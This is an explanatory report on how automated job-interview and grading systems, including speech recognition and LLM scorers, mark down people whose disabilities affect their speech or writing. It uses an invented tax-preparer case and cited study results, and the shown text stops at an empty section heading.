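# Disability and automated assessment: how AI evaluators penalise atypical communication

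## How automated assessors judge communication, and who is affected

Automated assessors are software that judges people's work or ability by turning their speech, writing or behaviour into a score, a rank or a decision. Employers use them to sift job applicants, and teachers use them to mark essays and tests. Most of these systems can judge what a person knows only through how that person communicates. Atypical communication is speech, writing, timing or expression that differs from the norm because of a disability, or because of the tools a person uses to manage one. If an assessor treats that difference as a lack of ability, a capable person gets a low score.

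In an invented case, a tax preparer who stutters and has nine years of experience applies for a job at a large accounting firm. The first stage is a recorded interview in which questions appear on a screen and he answers into his webcam against a timer. He is asked whether an unmarried client owes federal tax on the gain from a house she bought for $300,000, lived in for six years and then sold for $480,000. He correctly answers that she doesn't, because a single seller can exclude up to $250,000 of gain if she owned and lived in the house for at least two of the five years before the sale. His answer takes 80 seconds, where a fluent speaker might need 30, because he repeats the first sound of several words and blocks (gets stuck in silence) before "exclude". The system gives him 9 points out of 20, and two days later he receives a rejection email.

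### From answer to decision

Five steps lie between his answer and that email.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Speech, video or typing, with its timing | A recording or a text file | An 80-second video with several silent gaps |
| Transcription | The audio | Text | A transcript with "conclude" in place of "exclude", and without the two-year condition |
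| Scoring | The transcript, the question and a rubric (a list of criteria with points for each) | A number for each criterion | 9 out of 20 |
| Ranking | Every applicant's total | An ordered list | 143rd of 200 |
| Decision | The list and a cut-off | An invitation or a rejection | The firm invites the top 40 |

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns speech into text, and engineers usually judge it by its word error rate, roughly the share of words it gets wrong. In newer systems, a large language model (LLM), which is trained to predict text, then compares the transcript with the rubric. Older scoring software learns from past interviews that human raters marked, so it picks up the raters' preferences along with their expertise. The steps vary, since an essay needs no transcription, a CV screener may start at the scoring step, and some products have scored the voice or the face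 directly.

Each step uses only the output of the previous one. The scoring model never receives the tax preparer's voice, so it cannot detect that they said "exclude", not "conclude".

Suppose the rubric gives up to five points each for the right conclusion, the right reason, clarity and concision, and the tax preparer scores 4, 2, 2 and 1, a total of 9. A tax expert who listened to the recording would give him full marks on the conclusion and the reason, so he lost four points because of the bad transcript. He lost the other seven on clarity and concision. A fluent applicant who muddles the two-year rule scores 3, 3, 5 and 5, a total of 16. Perfect transcription would raise the tax preparer's score only to 13, because it would not recover the points he lost on clarity and concision, and he would still finish behind someone who knows less about tax.

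When applicants are ranked, a few points can decide whether someone near the cut-off gets an interview or a rejection. Firms often say that a person makes the final decision, which may well be true for the applicants whose files someone opens. But if someone opens only the top 40 files, the applicant ranked 143rd is rejected without human review.

The table also leaves out a step before capture, when the person has to take in the question. A Deaf applicant can fail at that step. In a 2025 complaint, a Deaf woman known as D.K. alleges that an employer refused her request for captioning in an automated interview.

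### Assessors that ask as well as score

The system in the invented case is a one-shot scorer, which receives a finished answer and returns a number. An agentic assessor is an AI system that runs an assessment over several steps. It asks a question, follows up on the reply, scores, ranks, and may act on the result by booking a second interview or sending a rejection.

A one-shot scorer gives the tax preparer no chance to clarify his garbled sentence. An agentic assessor could do what a good human interviewer does without thinking, and ask him what the client has to show to qualify. He could then repeat the two-year rule, perhaps in words that the speech recognition software handles better.

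When an automated interviewer chooses questions based on earlier answers, one misreading can affect the rest of the interview. If the system takes a stammering applicant's garbled sentence as a sign that he doesn't know the answer, it may move him on to easier questions, and he never gets the hard ones on which he would have stood out. Two applicants may face different questions, which makes it harder to show afterwards that the process treated them alike. The system also has to work out when a speaker has finished, and a four-second block sounds much like the end of an answer. If it cuts in, he loses the rest of his sentence and probably some composure. If the system sends out rejections itself, a person may never review the interview.

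### The construct, and what lies outside it

Test designers call the ability they want to measure the "construct". In the invented interview, the construct is knowledge of tax rules. A construct-irrelevant factor is anything else that changes the score, such as the stutter, a cheap microphone or a bad night's sleep.

Every test has some error, but errors linked to disability don't average out. A bad night's sleep lowers an applicant's score on one day, while a stutter can lower his score in every interview that uses the same software. If thirty firms buy that software, all thirty may reject him for the same reason.

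The question for any feature that affects a score is whether it is part of the job or skill being assessed. Spelling is central to a spelling test but a side issue in a history essay. Eye contact with a webcam has no obvious relevance to a warehouse planner's work.

Sometimes communication is a legitimate thing to assess. An air traffic controller has to give instructions without delay that pilots understand the first time, and a test of reading aloud measures fluency by design. Even the tax preparer has to explain things to clients, so his rubric could fairly include some version of "clarity". But his job is to make sure the client understands her tax position, and a pause before "exclude" has very little to do with that. The time he takes to speak is a poor measure of whether he is understood. Working conditions also differ from the assessment, because a client could ask him to repeat something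 and he could put the advice in writing.

An employer and an applicant can disagree in good faith about where this line falls, and American employers have to answer a version of the question under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), the main federal disability law. Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić (2026) would move the line a long way. *Unheard in the Digital Age*, their review of research on speech differences and technology, argues that institutions routinely mistake fluency for competence and should change what they count as competence, rather than grant exceptions to people who fall short of it. This argument is persuasive for the tax preparer but harder to apply to the control tower.

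The same review shows that the problem predates software. It cites studies going back to 1983 in which hiring panels were less willing to recommend people who stutter for jobs that involve communication. It also cites a 2006 survey in which more than 70% of people who stutter believed that their speech limited their employability, and more than half avoided jobs that require a lot of talking. The review argues a case, and some of its evidence is old. Still, it is relevant to judging an automated assessor, because the fair comparison is with the human interviewers it replaces, who have biases of their own, and because some of the people the assessor might have harmed will never have applied.

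### Whose communication differs

The groups that come up most often in research and in complaints are these.

- **People who stutter** repeat or stretch sounds, or block before a word, while knowing exactly what they want to say.
- **People with dysarthria** have weak or poorly controlled speech muscles, as in cerebral palsy or ALS (a progressive disease of the nerves that control movement), and may sound slurred, quiet or slow.
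- **People with aphasia**, usually after a stroke, have trouble finding words, building sentences or following speech, though they may know as much about their subject as before.
- **Deaf people** may sign as their first language and write English as their second, may speak with an unfamiliar accent, and may need captions or an interpreter to get the question at all.
- **Autistic people** may use little eye contact or an even tone of voice, take a question literally, or give far more or less detail than the asker expected.
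- **People with dyslexia** read more slowly and misspell more often than their grasp of a subject would suggest.
- **People with ADHD** may lose the thread, jump between points or talk fast, especially against a clock.
- **People who use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC)**, meaning tools such as speech-generating devices, compose what they say by typing or by selecting words or symbols, which takes much longer than speaking.

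Communication differences affect automated assessment at different stages. Dysarthria mostly causes errors in automatic speech recognition, because the words are right but sound unusual. With aphasia, the transcript can be accurate and the answer can still read badly. Dyslexia may not matter in a spoken interview but may matter a great deal in a timed reading test. An AAC user's synthetic voice might be the easiest to transcribe, but the recording time might run out halfway through the answer.

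People within a group differ widely as well. Stuttering varies between speakers and from day to day in the same speaker, and it often gets worse under pressure. One Deaf applicant may talk and lipread, while another signs and has never used speech at work. Many people also belong to two groups at once. Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić add that someone who stutters in a regional dialect faces two sources of error that speech software rarely handles together. They also describe masking, where people script conversations in advance, suppress fidgeting or natural pauses, or avoid speaking altogether to pass as typical. An applicant who masks well may get a good score but end up exhausted, which the score will not show.

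In *Cripping AI*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that even clinicians disagree about many diagnostic categories, and that some now prefer to start from what a person needs. They object in particular to systems that treat neurotypical habits, such as steady eye contact, as the standard and everything else as a deficit. Testing an assessor by diagnosis also has practical problems. An average for "autistic applicants" can look fine while the software fails those who speak least, and a study that recruits by diagnosis will miss people who were never diagnosed. Testing by feature (long pauses, unusual spelling, a synthetic voice) avoids some of these problems, but it can't replace asking disabled people what happened to them.

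Tang and colleagues cite the World Health Organization's estimate that 1.3 billion people, about 16% of the world's population, live with significant disability. That figure includes many disabilities that don't affect communication, so it is a very loose upper limit on the number of people at risk.

### How widely employers and teachers use automated assessment

Surveys of AI in hiring give different answers depending on whom they ask and what they count. SHRM, the American professional body for human resources staff, polled its research panel in December 2025. Of the respondents, 39% said their HR departments used AI, and 27% said they used it in recruiting. AI was used somewhere in HR at 60% of organisations with at least 5,000 employees, but at only 33% of those with fewer than 100. Large employers handle far more applications than small ones, so an applicant's chance of encountering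 AI is probably higher than the 27% suggests. However, most of the uses SHRM recorded were routine, such as parsing CVs and scheduling interviews, and did not involve judging how anyone speaks. The figures are rough, because SHRM did not weight the answers and gives the sample as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another.

AI adoption appears slower in Britain. ISE's *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025) uses the Institute of Student Employers' survey of firms that hire graduates and school leavers. It distinguishes automation, where preset rules pass or reject a candidate, from AI, which learns from data to rank or filter more complex material. In-person interviews, group tasks, role plays and case studies remained between 94% and 100% fully human. AI working alone was rare, reaching 15% for game-based assessments and 8% for other psychometric tests. These figures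 count against the bleaker accounts of AI hiring, at least for the stages where candidates meet recruiters face to face.

Automation without AI was much more common. Employers had fully automated 57% of numerical reasoning tests, 53% of situational judgement tests and 49% of verbal reasoning tests. A timed verbal reasoning test can hold back a dyslexic applicant whether or not it uses AI. Ulster University's 2025 survey of graduate employers found far lower AI adoption in recruitment, at only 4%, and many employers were deeply sceptical of it.

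In the 2025 ISE survey, 62% of employers expected to use AI in recruitment and 70% expected to increase automation in selection over the next five years. One reason is the volume of applications. ISE (2026) counted 141 for each graduate role, more than most recruitment teams could read carefully.

Few American teachers use AI to grade. In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), which covered 545 teachers in April and May, 62% had used AI in their work, but only 15% of those, or about 9% of all teachers, had used it for grading or written feedback. More teachers used AI-detection software, which estimates whether a machine wrote a text, to inform their grading. Among those who had used such software, 26% relied on it at least a little when grading, or roughly one in seven teachers overall.

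Teachers who grade with AI mostly decide for themselves how to do it. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* (Ash and Senseman) reports that 58% of the 2,069 public school teachers Gallup surveyed in February and March 2026 had no guidance of any kind on using AI for grading and feedback. Of those who had some, 36% said it encouraged the practice, 10% said it discouraged it, and the rest had guidance that did neither. One teacher may therefore use an LLM to grade a dyslexic pupil's essay while another in the same school does not, with no school policy on what the software should ignore.

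## Speech recognition: how misheard words lower a score

In the invented interview, transcription errors such as "conclude" for "exclude" lowered the tax preparer's score by four points. The number of points an applicant loses to such errors depends on how many words the speech recognition software gets wrong and which ones.

### Word error rate

The exact formula for the word error rate (WER) is:

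WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substitutions, where the transcript has a different word from the one spoken. D is the number of deletions, where the transcript omits a spoken word. I is the number of insertions, where the transcript adds a word nobody spoke. N is the number of words the person said.

Suppose an applicant for a supervisor's job has dysarthria, and the interview asks what she would do about a team member who keeps arriving late. She answers, "I would ask the employee why she was often late." The software transcribes this as "I would ask the employer while she was off in late." It has made three substitutions ("employer" for "employee", "while" for "why" and "off" for "often") and one insertion ("in"). That is four errors in ten spoken words, so the word error rate (WER) is 40%.

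A rubric for this question would probably give points for talking to the employee and for finding out the cause. Her answer does both, but in the transcript she seems to bypass the employee while the employee is away. An LLM might work out what she actually said from context, or it might score the sentence as written.

WER counts every word equally, so it is only a rough guide to this kind of damage. If the software had dropped "I", "would", "the" and "was", the transcript would read "ask employee why she often late". The WER would also be 40%, but any reader would understand the answer. If the only mistake had been "employer" for "employee", the WER would be 10%, but the answer would still be wrong.

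*Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested live dictation software and found that every system had a word error rate between 0.8% and 2.5% on normal speech. However, four of them left out 26% to 32% of whispered words, while the others left out at most 3%. Whispering is an imperfect stand-in for a weak voice, but these results suggest that a system can do very well on the usual benchmark and still miss much of what a quiet speaker says.

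### Dysarthria

*Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2026) tested eight commercial services on 17 and 18 September 2025. Four were conventional speech recognition products: AssemblyAI, two versions of Deepgram's Nova-3, and OpenAI's Whisper large-v3. The other four were general models that accept audio as well as text: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. The recordings came from TORGO, a public collection of speech from eight people with dysarthria caused by cerebral palsy or ALS, recorded with a head-mounted microphone. Alsayegh and Masood kept 732 utterances of at least three words and ran each service on its default settings.

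| Severity | Speakers (utterances) | Lowest WER | Highest WER | Transcripts with no errors | Transcripts at 100% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 (195) | 0.9% (GPT-4o) | 7.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 87.2% | 0.6% |
| Moderate | 2 (253) | 17.7% (Whisper) | 31.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 42.7% | 5.4% |
| Severe | 4 (284) | 51.8% (AssemblyAI) | 68.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 9.9% | 27.8% |

The leading services got about 1% to 2% of words wrong for speakers with mild dysarthria, which is close to their error rate on typical speech. Speech recognition therefore doesn't fail everyone with a speech disability, and misheard words would probably lower the score of an applicant with mild dysarthria very little.

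For severe dysarthria, every service had a word error rate (WER) above 51%. About one transcript in ten was perfect, but more than a quarter had at least as many errors as words. Two speakers both labelled "severe" had average error rates of 49.3% and 77.5% across the eight services.

Of 1,857 transcripts with a WER of 50% or more, only 23 stayed close in meaning to the original, according to an automatic similarity measure. Some failures were obvious, as when GPT-4o turned "Usually minus several buttons" into a string of Welsh-looking words, or when Gemini 2.5 Flash once produced about 4,000 words for an eight-word sentence. (Insertions can push WER far above 100%, so Alsayegh and Masood capped each utterance's WER at 100%.) Other failures would be hard for a reviewer to spot without the audio, such as GPT-4o's transcription of "The misguided souls have lost their way" as "The soldiers have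 lost."

Some models made fewer errors when Alsayegh and Masood told them to transcribe the English speech word for word. GPT-4o's word error rate (WER) on severe dysarthria fell from 60.1% to 52.9%, and GPT-4o Mini's fell from 66.0% to about 55%. Most of the gain seems to have come from keeping the models in English, because without the instruction GPT-4o had switched to another language on 38 of the 284 severe utterances. The Gemini models did not improve on severe dysarthria, and on moderate dysarthria the longest version of the instruction raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's WER from 22.5% to 27.1%. Even with the instruction, GPT-4o did no better than AssemblyAI did without one.

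These numbers come from very few people. Only four speakers had severe dysarthria, and one of them contributed just 20 utterances. The severity labels come from the collection, not from a standard clinical assessment. The recordings are cleaner than most webcam audio. OpenAI and Google have since released successors to all four general models, so the results could differ now.

Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026), in *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, tested newer models on far more speakers, using 11,218 clinician-rated recordings from 437 people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy or Down syndrome. The best system had a WER of 13.4%, and Whisper large-v3 had 14.4%. These rates are much lower than those for severe dysarthria on TORGO, probably because the larger sample has many more people with milder dysarthria. Errors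 still rose sharply with severity for every model.

One study mainly tested whether ten audio-language models would transcribe better if they were told about the speaker's condition. It gave them the speaker's diagnosis, then added clinicians' ratings of features such as imprecise consonants or a breathy voice. Four models barely changed and five got worse, one of them by 20 percentage points. The tenth seemed to improve a lot, but only because it had been describing the audio instead of transcribing it, which any structured prompt fixed.

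For two of the models, Moure and colleagues then replaced the speaker's ratings with another speaker's, or with unrelated text of the same length. Both did about as badly as with the correct ratings, so they were not using the clinical information. An applicant who disclosed a diagnosis so that software like this could adjust to her speech would give up some privacy and get no benefit.

Context helped a little after the researchers trained a model on dysarthric speech, but mainly on the hardest utterances. Supplying the clinical details only for those utterances cut the remaining errors by about 10%. In that test, the researchers already knew which utterances were hard, but an interview system would have to identify them.

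### Deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers

Some Deaf applicants answer aloud, by choice or because the interview accepts nothing else. Zhao, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Automatic Speech Recognition System Performance*, ran 850 recordings of 24 deaf or hard-of-hearing people and nine hearing people through services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The average word error rate was 52.6% for the deaf or hard-of-hearing speakers and 5.0% for the hearing speakers.

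WER varied widely around the 52.6% average. It was 9.5% for speakers with high intelligibility, which the researchers considered comparable to the hearing group, 46.6% for those with medium intelligibility, and 85.9% for those with low intelligibility. People who lost their hearing before they learned to speak had a WER of 80.5%, compared with 37.1% for those who lost it later. The rate was 19.7% for people who communicated only by speech and 70.2% for those who mainly signed.

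The exact percentages may not mean much with 24 people split into so many subgroups, and the services have changed since. But the gap between highly intelligible speakers and everyone else is too large for the sample size to explain. An interview that accepts only speech will produce a mostly wrong transcript for a Deaf person who mainly signs, whatever she knows about the job.

### Stuttering

The correct transcript of stuttered speech can depend on what it is for. If someone says "you're you're you're a bully", a speech therapist may want every repetition, while a person dictating a letter wants "you're a bully". In *What Counts as an Error?*, Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026) tested 11 openly available speech recognition models against both kinds of transcript, using 3,430 recordings from interviews with people who stutter.

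NVIDIA's Canary had the lowest word error rate against the intended words, at 13.9%, and Whisper large-v3 had 16.1%. Against a verbatim transcript, their error rates were 22.0% and 25.0%. Another NVIDIA model was the best at verbatim transcription, at 17.2%, but ranked fifth on the intended words, at 27.4%. An employer that chose its software from the verbatim ranking would send speakers' repetitions on to the scorer.

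In a job interview, the intended version is fairer, because repeating a sound has no bearing on what the applicant knows about tax. Software that removes repetitions helps the applicant when it works, but when it fails, it can turn a fragment into a plausible wrong word. Whisper transcribed the sentence above as "your your bullet". In another recording, Canary changed "just kind of bureaucratic stuff" into "just kind of your bureaucratic self". Toyin and colleagues found that stretched sounds caused the fewest errors, while repeated parts of words and repeated phrases caused the most.

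More disfluency does not always mean a worse transcript. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026), which covers spontaneous speech in general rather than stuttering specifically, found no consistent link between how many words a speaker repeated or broke off and how well the software did. The software transcribed those words correctly only 30% to 56% of the time, yet the speaker with the most disfluencies had about an average number of errors overall. The number of times someone stutters is therefore a weak predictor of how accurate their transcript will be.

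### Aphasia

People with aphasia often speak slowly and leave long gaps. Kusuma, Bello and Brown (2026), in *AphaVoice*, cite speaking rates of 61 to 88 words a minute, against about 140 for healthy people of similar age. They also cite research in which WER on aphasic speech ranged from 20% to 60%, with a mean of 38%. More recent software may do better. *Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four ASR systems in which the best had a median WER of about 21%. Here too, errors closely tracked severity in a clinical evaluation of Whisper cited in *AS-ASR* (2025).

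All four systems in the 2025 comparison also under-represented verbs. That could matter a good deal in a job interview, where many questions are about what the applicant did. The answer "I called the client and corrected the return" loses most of its value if the transcript keeps only "client" and "return".

### Text that nobody spoke

Some transcripts contain whole sentences that the speaker never said. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, documented this in the version of Whisper that OpenAI offered in 2023. They used it to transcribe 13,140 short interview recordings twice, some from people with aphasia and some from a comparison group without it. They looked for passages that were not in the audio and that changed between runs, then checked the candidates by hand.

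About 1.4% of transcripts contained invented text. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", but the transcript also included a description of softened butter in a large mixing bowl. Another speaker retold a story about a boy and an umbrella, and the transcript added a passage about killing people. The researchers judged the invented text harmful in 38% of cases, because it involved violence, made up facts about someone, or imitated an authority such as a broadcaster.

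The researchers cut the audio into roughly sentence-long pieces and found invented passages in the transcripts of 1.7% of pieces from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. The gap is wider per word spoken, because people with aphasia said fewer words in each piece (12 on average, against 16). They had about 1.4 invented passages per thousand words, against 0.75 for the other speakers. Recordings with more silence were also more likely to produce invented passages. Silence or very faint sound made up 41% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 15% of the others.

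By December 2023, OpenAI's updates had stopped Whisper from inventing text in all but 12 of the 187 recordings where it had done so. Nine of those 12 were from people with aphasia. Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable inventions when they ran the same 187 recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI. This is reassuring about those products, but the researchers had picked the recordings because Whisper failed on them. They named hiring as a setting where an invented violent sentence could get an applicant rejected, but they did not test a hiring system.

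The downloadable versions of Whisper still have this problem. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested large-v3 on 42 clips of background room noise with no speech, and it wrote words for 61.9% of them. Other reported rates range from 40.3%, a figure cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), to 86.9% in Aparin, Popov and colleagues' *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026). The rates differ partly because the researchers used different sounds, and some counted a stray full stop as output while others counted only words.

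These tests contain no speech, so they don't give the rate for an interview answer. In recordings of almost entirely continuous speech, Zolkepli found obvious inventions in well under 1% of clips. The concern is for answers with long silences, such as those of someone who blocks or needs time to find a word. Some systems instead treat silence as the end of the answer, which is a time-limit problem.

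### Why the errors happen

Software makers have very little atypical speech to train on. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (Condado and Lobo, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained Whisper large-v3 on about 5 million hours of audio, largely from people with typical speech. The largest collection of dysarthric speech, the Speech Accessibility Project, has recordings from 959 people. Researchers have to apply for access, and Alsayegh and Masood left it out of their study because approval would have taken too long.

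The second cause is the way many of these systems work. Whisper has one part that processes the sound and another, the decoder, that writes text one piece at a time, based on both the sound and the words it has already written. The decoder is in effect a language model. When the sound is clear, it mostly determines the words. When the sound is slurred, broken or absent, the decoder relies on what text is likely to come next. This would explain why these systems can transcribe severely dysarthric speech as a fluent sentence about soldiers, or silence as a sentence about butter.

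The same mechanism lets the software "correct" repetitions. Toyin and colleagues compared models that rely heavily on previous words with models that rely mostly on the sound at each moment. The first kind was generally better at transcribing what the speaker intended to say, and the second at transcribing the speech verbatim. The pattern held among models that NVIDIA had trained on the same data, so differences in training data cannot fully explain it.

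The third cause is that much of the text developers train on was written as captions or subtitles, which normally leave out "um", false starts and repeated words, so the software learns to write nothing for these sounds. Whisper's tendency to write "thank you for watching" over silence or music probably comes from captions too. Testing reinforces the omissions, because most researchers compare the output with a cleaned-up transcript, and a model scores better if it deletes disfluencies. Toyin and colleagues looked at recent papers from the main speech conferences and found only one that reported results against both cleaned-up and verbatim transcripts.

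Deleting a stutter is harmless, but the software can't always tell a stutter from an intentional repetition. An applicant who says "I told him no, no refund without a receipt" needs both instances of "no" in the transcript.

### What reduces the errors

The most effective general remedy so far is to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further, on disordered speech. Moure and colleagues did this with Voxtral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, and cut its WER on dysarthric speech from 13.9% to 6.7%. They tested it only on speakers it had not trained on, so the gain should carry over to a new applicant with similar speech. A second, weaker model improved from 30.2% to 20.4%. In a 2025 competition built on the Speech Accessibility Project, the winning team fine-tuned another model and reached 6.0% and 8.1% on the two test sets.

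Gains for stuttering have been smaller. In *STEAMROLLER* (2026), fine-tuning a small version of Whisper lowered its WER from 21.5% to 18.3%. Training may not always require real recordings. *Stuttering-Aware Automatic Speech Recognition for Indonesian Language* (2026) trained Whisper on artificially generated stuttering, and errors fell on both stuttered and fluent speech. If that result holds in other languages, vendors can't easily argue that serving people who stutter would make the product worse for everyone else.

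However, fixing one problem can make another worse. Zolkepli tested a Whisper model that its developers had fine-tuned on non-speech audio so that it would not produce text during silence. It wrote words for only 16.7% of the silent clips, but it deleted 58% of clips in which a word or phrase was repeated. A vendor that chose this model to avoid invented text might erase part of what a person who stutters says. Zolkepli's own version, trained on non-speech audio and synthetic speech containing the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, reduced invented text on silence to 2.4%. It also transcribed 82.7% of those phrases when they were actually spoken, compared with 69.8% for the original.

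The largest gains for people with severe speech disabilities come from personal models, trained on one person's voice. Strangers have trouble understanding Paulo Condado, a researcher with cerebral palsy, but his family and close colleagues understand him well, so there was clearly a pattern for a model to learn. Condado and Lobo fine-tuned Whisper on a few hundred of his recorded utterances and tested it on 100 new ones. The word error rate fell from 30% to 12% for the large-v3 version and from 49% to 17% for a smaller version.

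Personal models can also do better than human listeners, who are the alternative in a job interview. *Tailored automatic speech recognition in global aphasia with dysarthria* describes software made for one patient with very severe aphasia. The software identified 72.7% of the patient's words, while 12 rehabilitation professionals averaged 56.8%. The vocabulary was only 13 words, far fewer than an interview would require, but the result suggests that a human interviewer may also mishear.

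Employers can't normally use a personal model like this for a one-off interview. Condado and Lobo estimate that building one takes a few hours of labelled recordings and a couple of days of computing, while an applicant may spend half an hour with an employer's software and never use it again. The employer's vendor usually runs one general model for all applicants. If an applicant already has a personal model, it is on her own device, and the interview platform bypasses it by taking her voice directly from the microphone. For the vendor to build one, she would have to give recordings that reveal a health condition to a company that hasn't hired her. Condado's solution was a phone app that repeats his words in a synthetic voice. In principle, the app could speak to an interviewer for him if the platform allowed it.

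*EvolveCaptions* (Wu and Jain, 2025) describes a quicker kind of personalisation. Hearing people corrected errors during live conversations with deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, who then recorded short phrases for retraining. In a preliminary test, the WER fell from 53% to 27% over four rounds. In the larger *EvolveCaptions* study (2025), it fell for all 12 participants within an hour, with about five minutes of recording each. But the method depends on a hearing person to correct errors, and an automated interview has no such person.

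Giving a general model a few samples of the speaker's voice along with the answer may be more promising for interviews, and it requires no retraining. Moure and colleagues cite a system based on Gemini 2.5 Flash that reached a word error rate of about 5% on dysarthric speech this way. An applicant could read a few set sentences aloud at the start, but a vendor would have to build that step and check that it works for people whose speech changes from day to day.

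Vendors could also let applicants correct the transcript before it is scored. Alsayegh and Masood recommend visible transcripts with easy correction for people with moderate dysarthria, although they did not test the idea. The tax preparer could have changed "conclude" back to "exclude" in a few seconds. Someone with severe dysarthria would have to fix about half the words, and might do better to type the whole answer.

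## Scoring the words: whether language models mark down unusual style

Even with a perfect transcript, the tax preparer would lose seven points on clarity and concision, because those marks depend on how he phrased his answer. The same problem can affect people assessed in writing, such as a dyslexic pupil whose essay an LLM grades.

### How an LLM produces a score

An LLM scorer receives a prompt containing instructions, the question, the rubric and the person's answer. It returns a score and usually a rationale, a few sentences explaining the score. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) used a simple version for simulated job interviews. The prompt told the model to rate each answer from 1 to 5 for "clarity, relevance, and depth", with 3 meaning that the candidate met the requirements. After ten questions, a second prompt gave the model all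 its scores and rationales and told it to advance the candidate, advance them with reservations, or reject them.

A rubric can make style part of the score. In *Towards Smarter Hiring*, Maity, Deroy and Sarkar (2025) had nine LLMs score 3,890 transcripts of mock interviews with students who spoke English as a second language. The rubric covered fluency, coherence, tone, relevance, conciseness and grammar, and the prompt also told the models to list every disfluency. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave scores close to those of three experienced HR managers.

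Marking fluency makes sense for students practising their English. If an accounting firm used the same rubric to assess a tax preparer who stutters, an LLM that applied it as written would take points off for the stutter every time. The firm could fix that by deleting the two or three lines about fluency.

A harder problem arises if an unusual style lowers marks on criteria unrelated to style. LLMs learn from text in which polished writing and sound content often go together, so a model could treat polish as a sign of knowledge. Researchers check for this with a matched-pair test, which compares the scores of two answers that differ in only one feature.

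### Hedged and confident answers

Kharchenko and colleagues ran a matched-pair test on hedging, the use of phrases such as "I think" or "it seems". They wrote two answers to each of 100 interview questions, mostly for software jobs. In one pair, the hedged answer began "I think one of my strengths is problem-solving" and the other began "My greatest strength is problem-solving". Seven small or openly available models each scored 20 simulated interviews per style, with ten randomly drawn questions in each interview.

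All seven models scored the confident answers higher than the hedged ones, and the average fell from 3.28 to 2.61, or about 20%. (The paper reports 25.6% because it divides the gap by the lower score.) The average score met the requirements for confident answers but not for hedged ones, and the models rejected hedged candidates more often. The gap ranged from about 0.4 points for a very small DeepSeek model to 1.3 points for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, one of the two largest models in the test.

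The rationales suggest that hedging affected more than the marks for communication. In a sample of 22 interviews, Llama 3.3 70B called the candidate clear in 8 of the 11 confident interviews and in none of the hedged ones. It credited five confident candidates, and none who hedged, with a clear understanding of the technical material.

Some of the gap may reflect content. Asked about juggling several projects, the hedged candidate says they try to prioritise by urgency and impact and keep track of deadlines. The confident candidate says much the same but also mentions using task management tools. A human interviewer might reasonably score the second answer slightly higher. It is hard to say how much of the 0.67-point gap this explains, but probably not all, since many of the pairs differ in little except wording.

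Instructions did not solve the problem. When Kharchenko and colleagues told the models to disregard hedging, the average gap shrank by 11%. Adding examples and requiring the models to reason aloud brought the reduction to 23%, but the gap grew for two of the seven. Further training, which pushed a model to score both versions alike, worked better. It cut the gap by about 59% across the five models that the researchers had the computing power to train, although one of the five barely changed. (The published figure of 66% compares those five with the starting average for all seven.)

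This experiment tests hedging, a style of speech, rather than disability. Kharchenko and colleagues chose it because women hedge slightly more than men in job interviews (22.1 hedges per thousand words against 20.3 in the research they cite). They offer no evidence that any disabled group hedges more, but their result is relevant here because it suggests that wording alone can probably change how an LLM rates someone's competence.

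A smaller test in the same paper is more relevant to disability. The researchers removed articles such as "the" and "a" from the answers, to imitate speakers whose first language has none. Some people with aphasia also drop these words, as do some Deaf people who write English as a second language. The change made a statistically significant difference to the scores from four of the seven models, but the paper does not report the size of the differences.

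### Right answers in the wrong English

The kind of question also matters. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote correct answers to 60 questions, 20 each in maths, Python programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer three times, once with spelling and grammar mistakes, once in slang, and once in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded all the answers out of 10, and the prompt told them not to penalise grammar, spelling, informal language or writing style.

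In maths and programming, the models mostly followed that instruction. Only one of the 12 combinations of model, subject and rewrite showed a significant penalty, of 0.4 points. Essays were a different matter:

| Change to the essay | Points lost, Llama 3.3 70B | Points lost, Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Slang | 1.90 | 1.20 |

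A model can check the result of a maths answer, so the wording around it hardly matters. An essay has no such result, so the model has to judge the argument from the sentences that express it. Argument and wording are also harder to separate in principle, because an argument rewritten in slang may really be less precise. Jadhav and colleagues wrote both the essays and the mistakes themselves. Every prompt included an instruction to ignore style, so the study can't show how much the instruction helped. Both models are now two years old.

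If the pattern holds for job interviews, the tax preparer's question is one of the safer ones, because the exclusion either covers the client's gain or does not. "Tell me about a time you dealt with a difficult colleague" is much more like an essay question, and many interviews consist largely of questions like that.

### Length, tone and assertiveness

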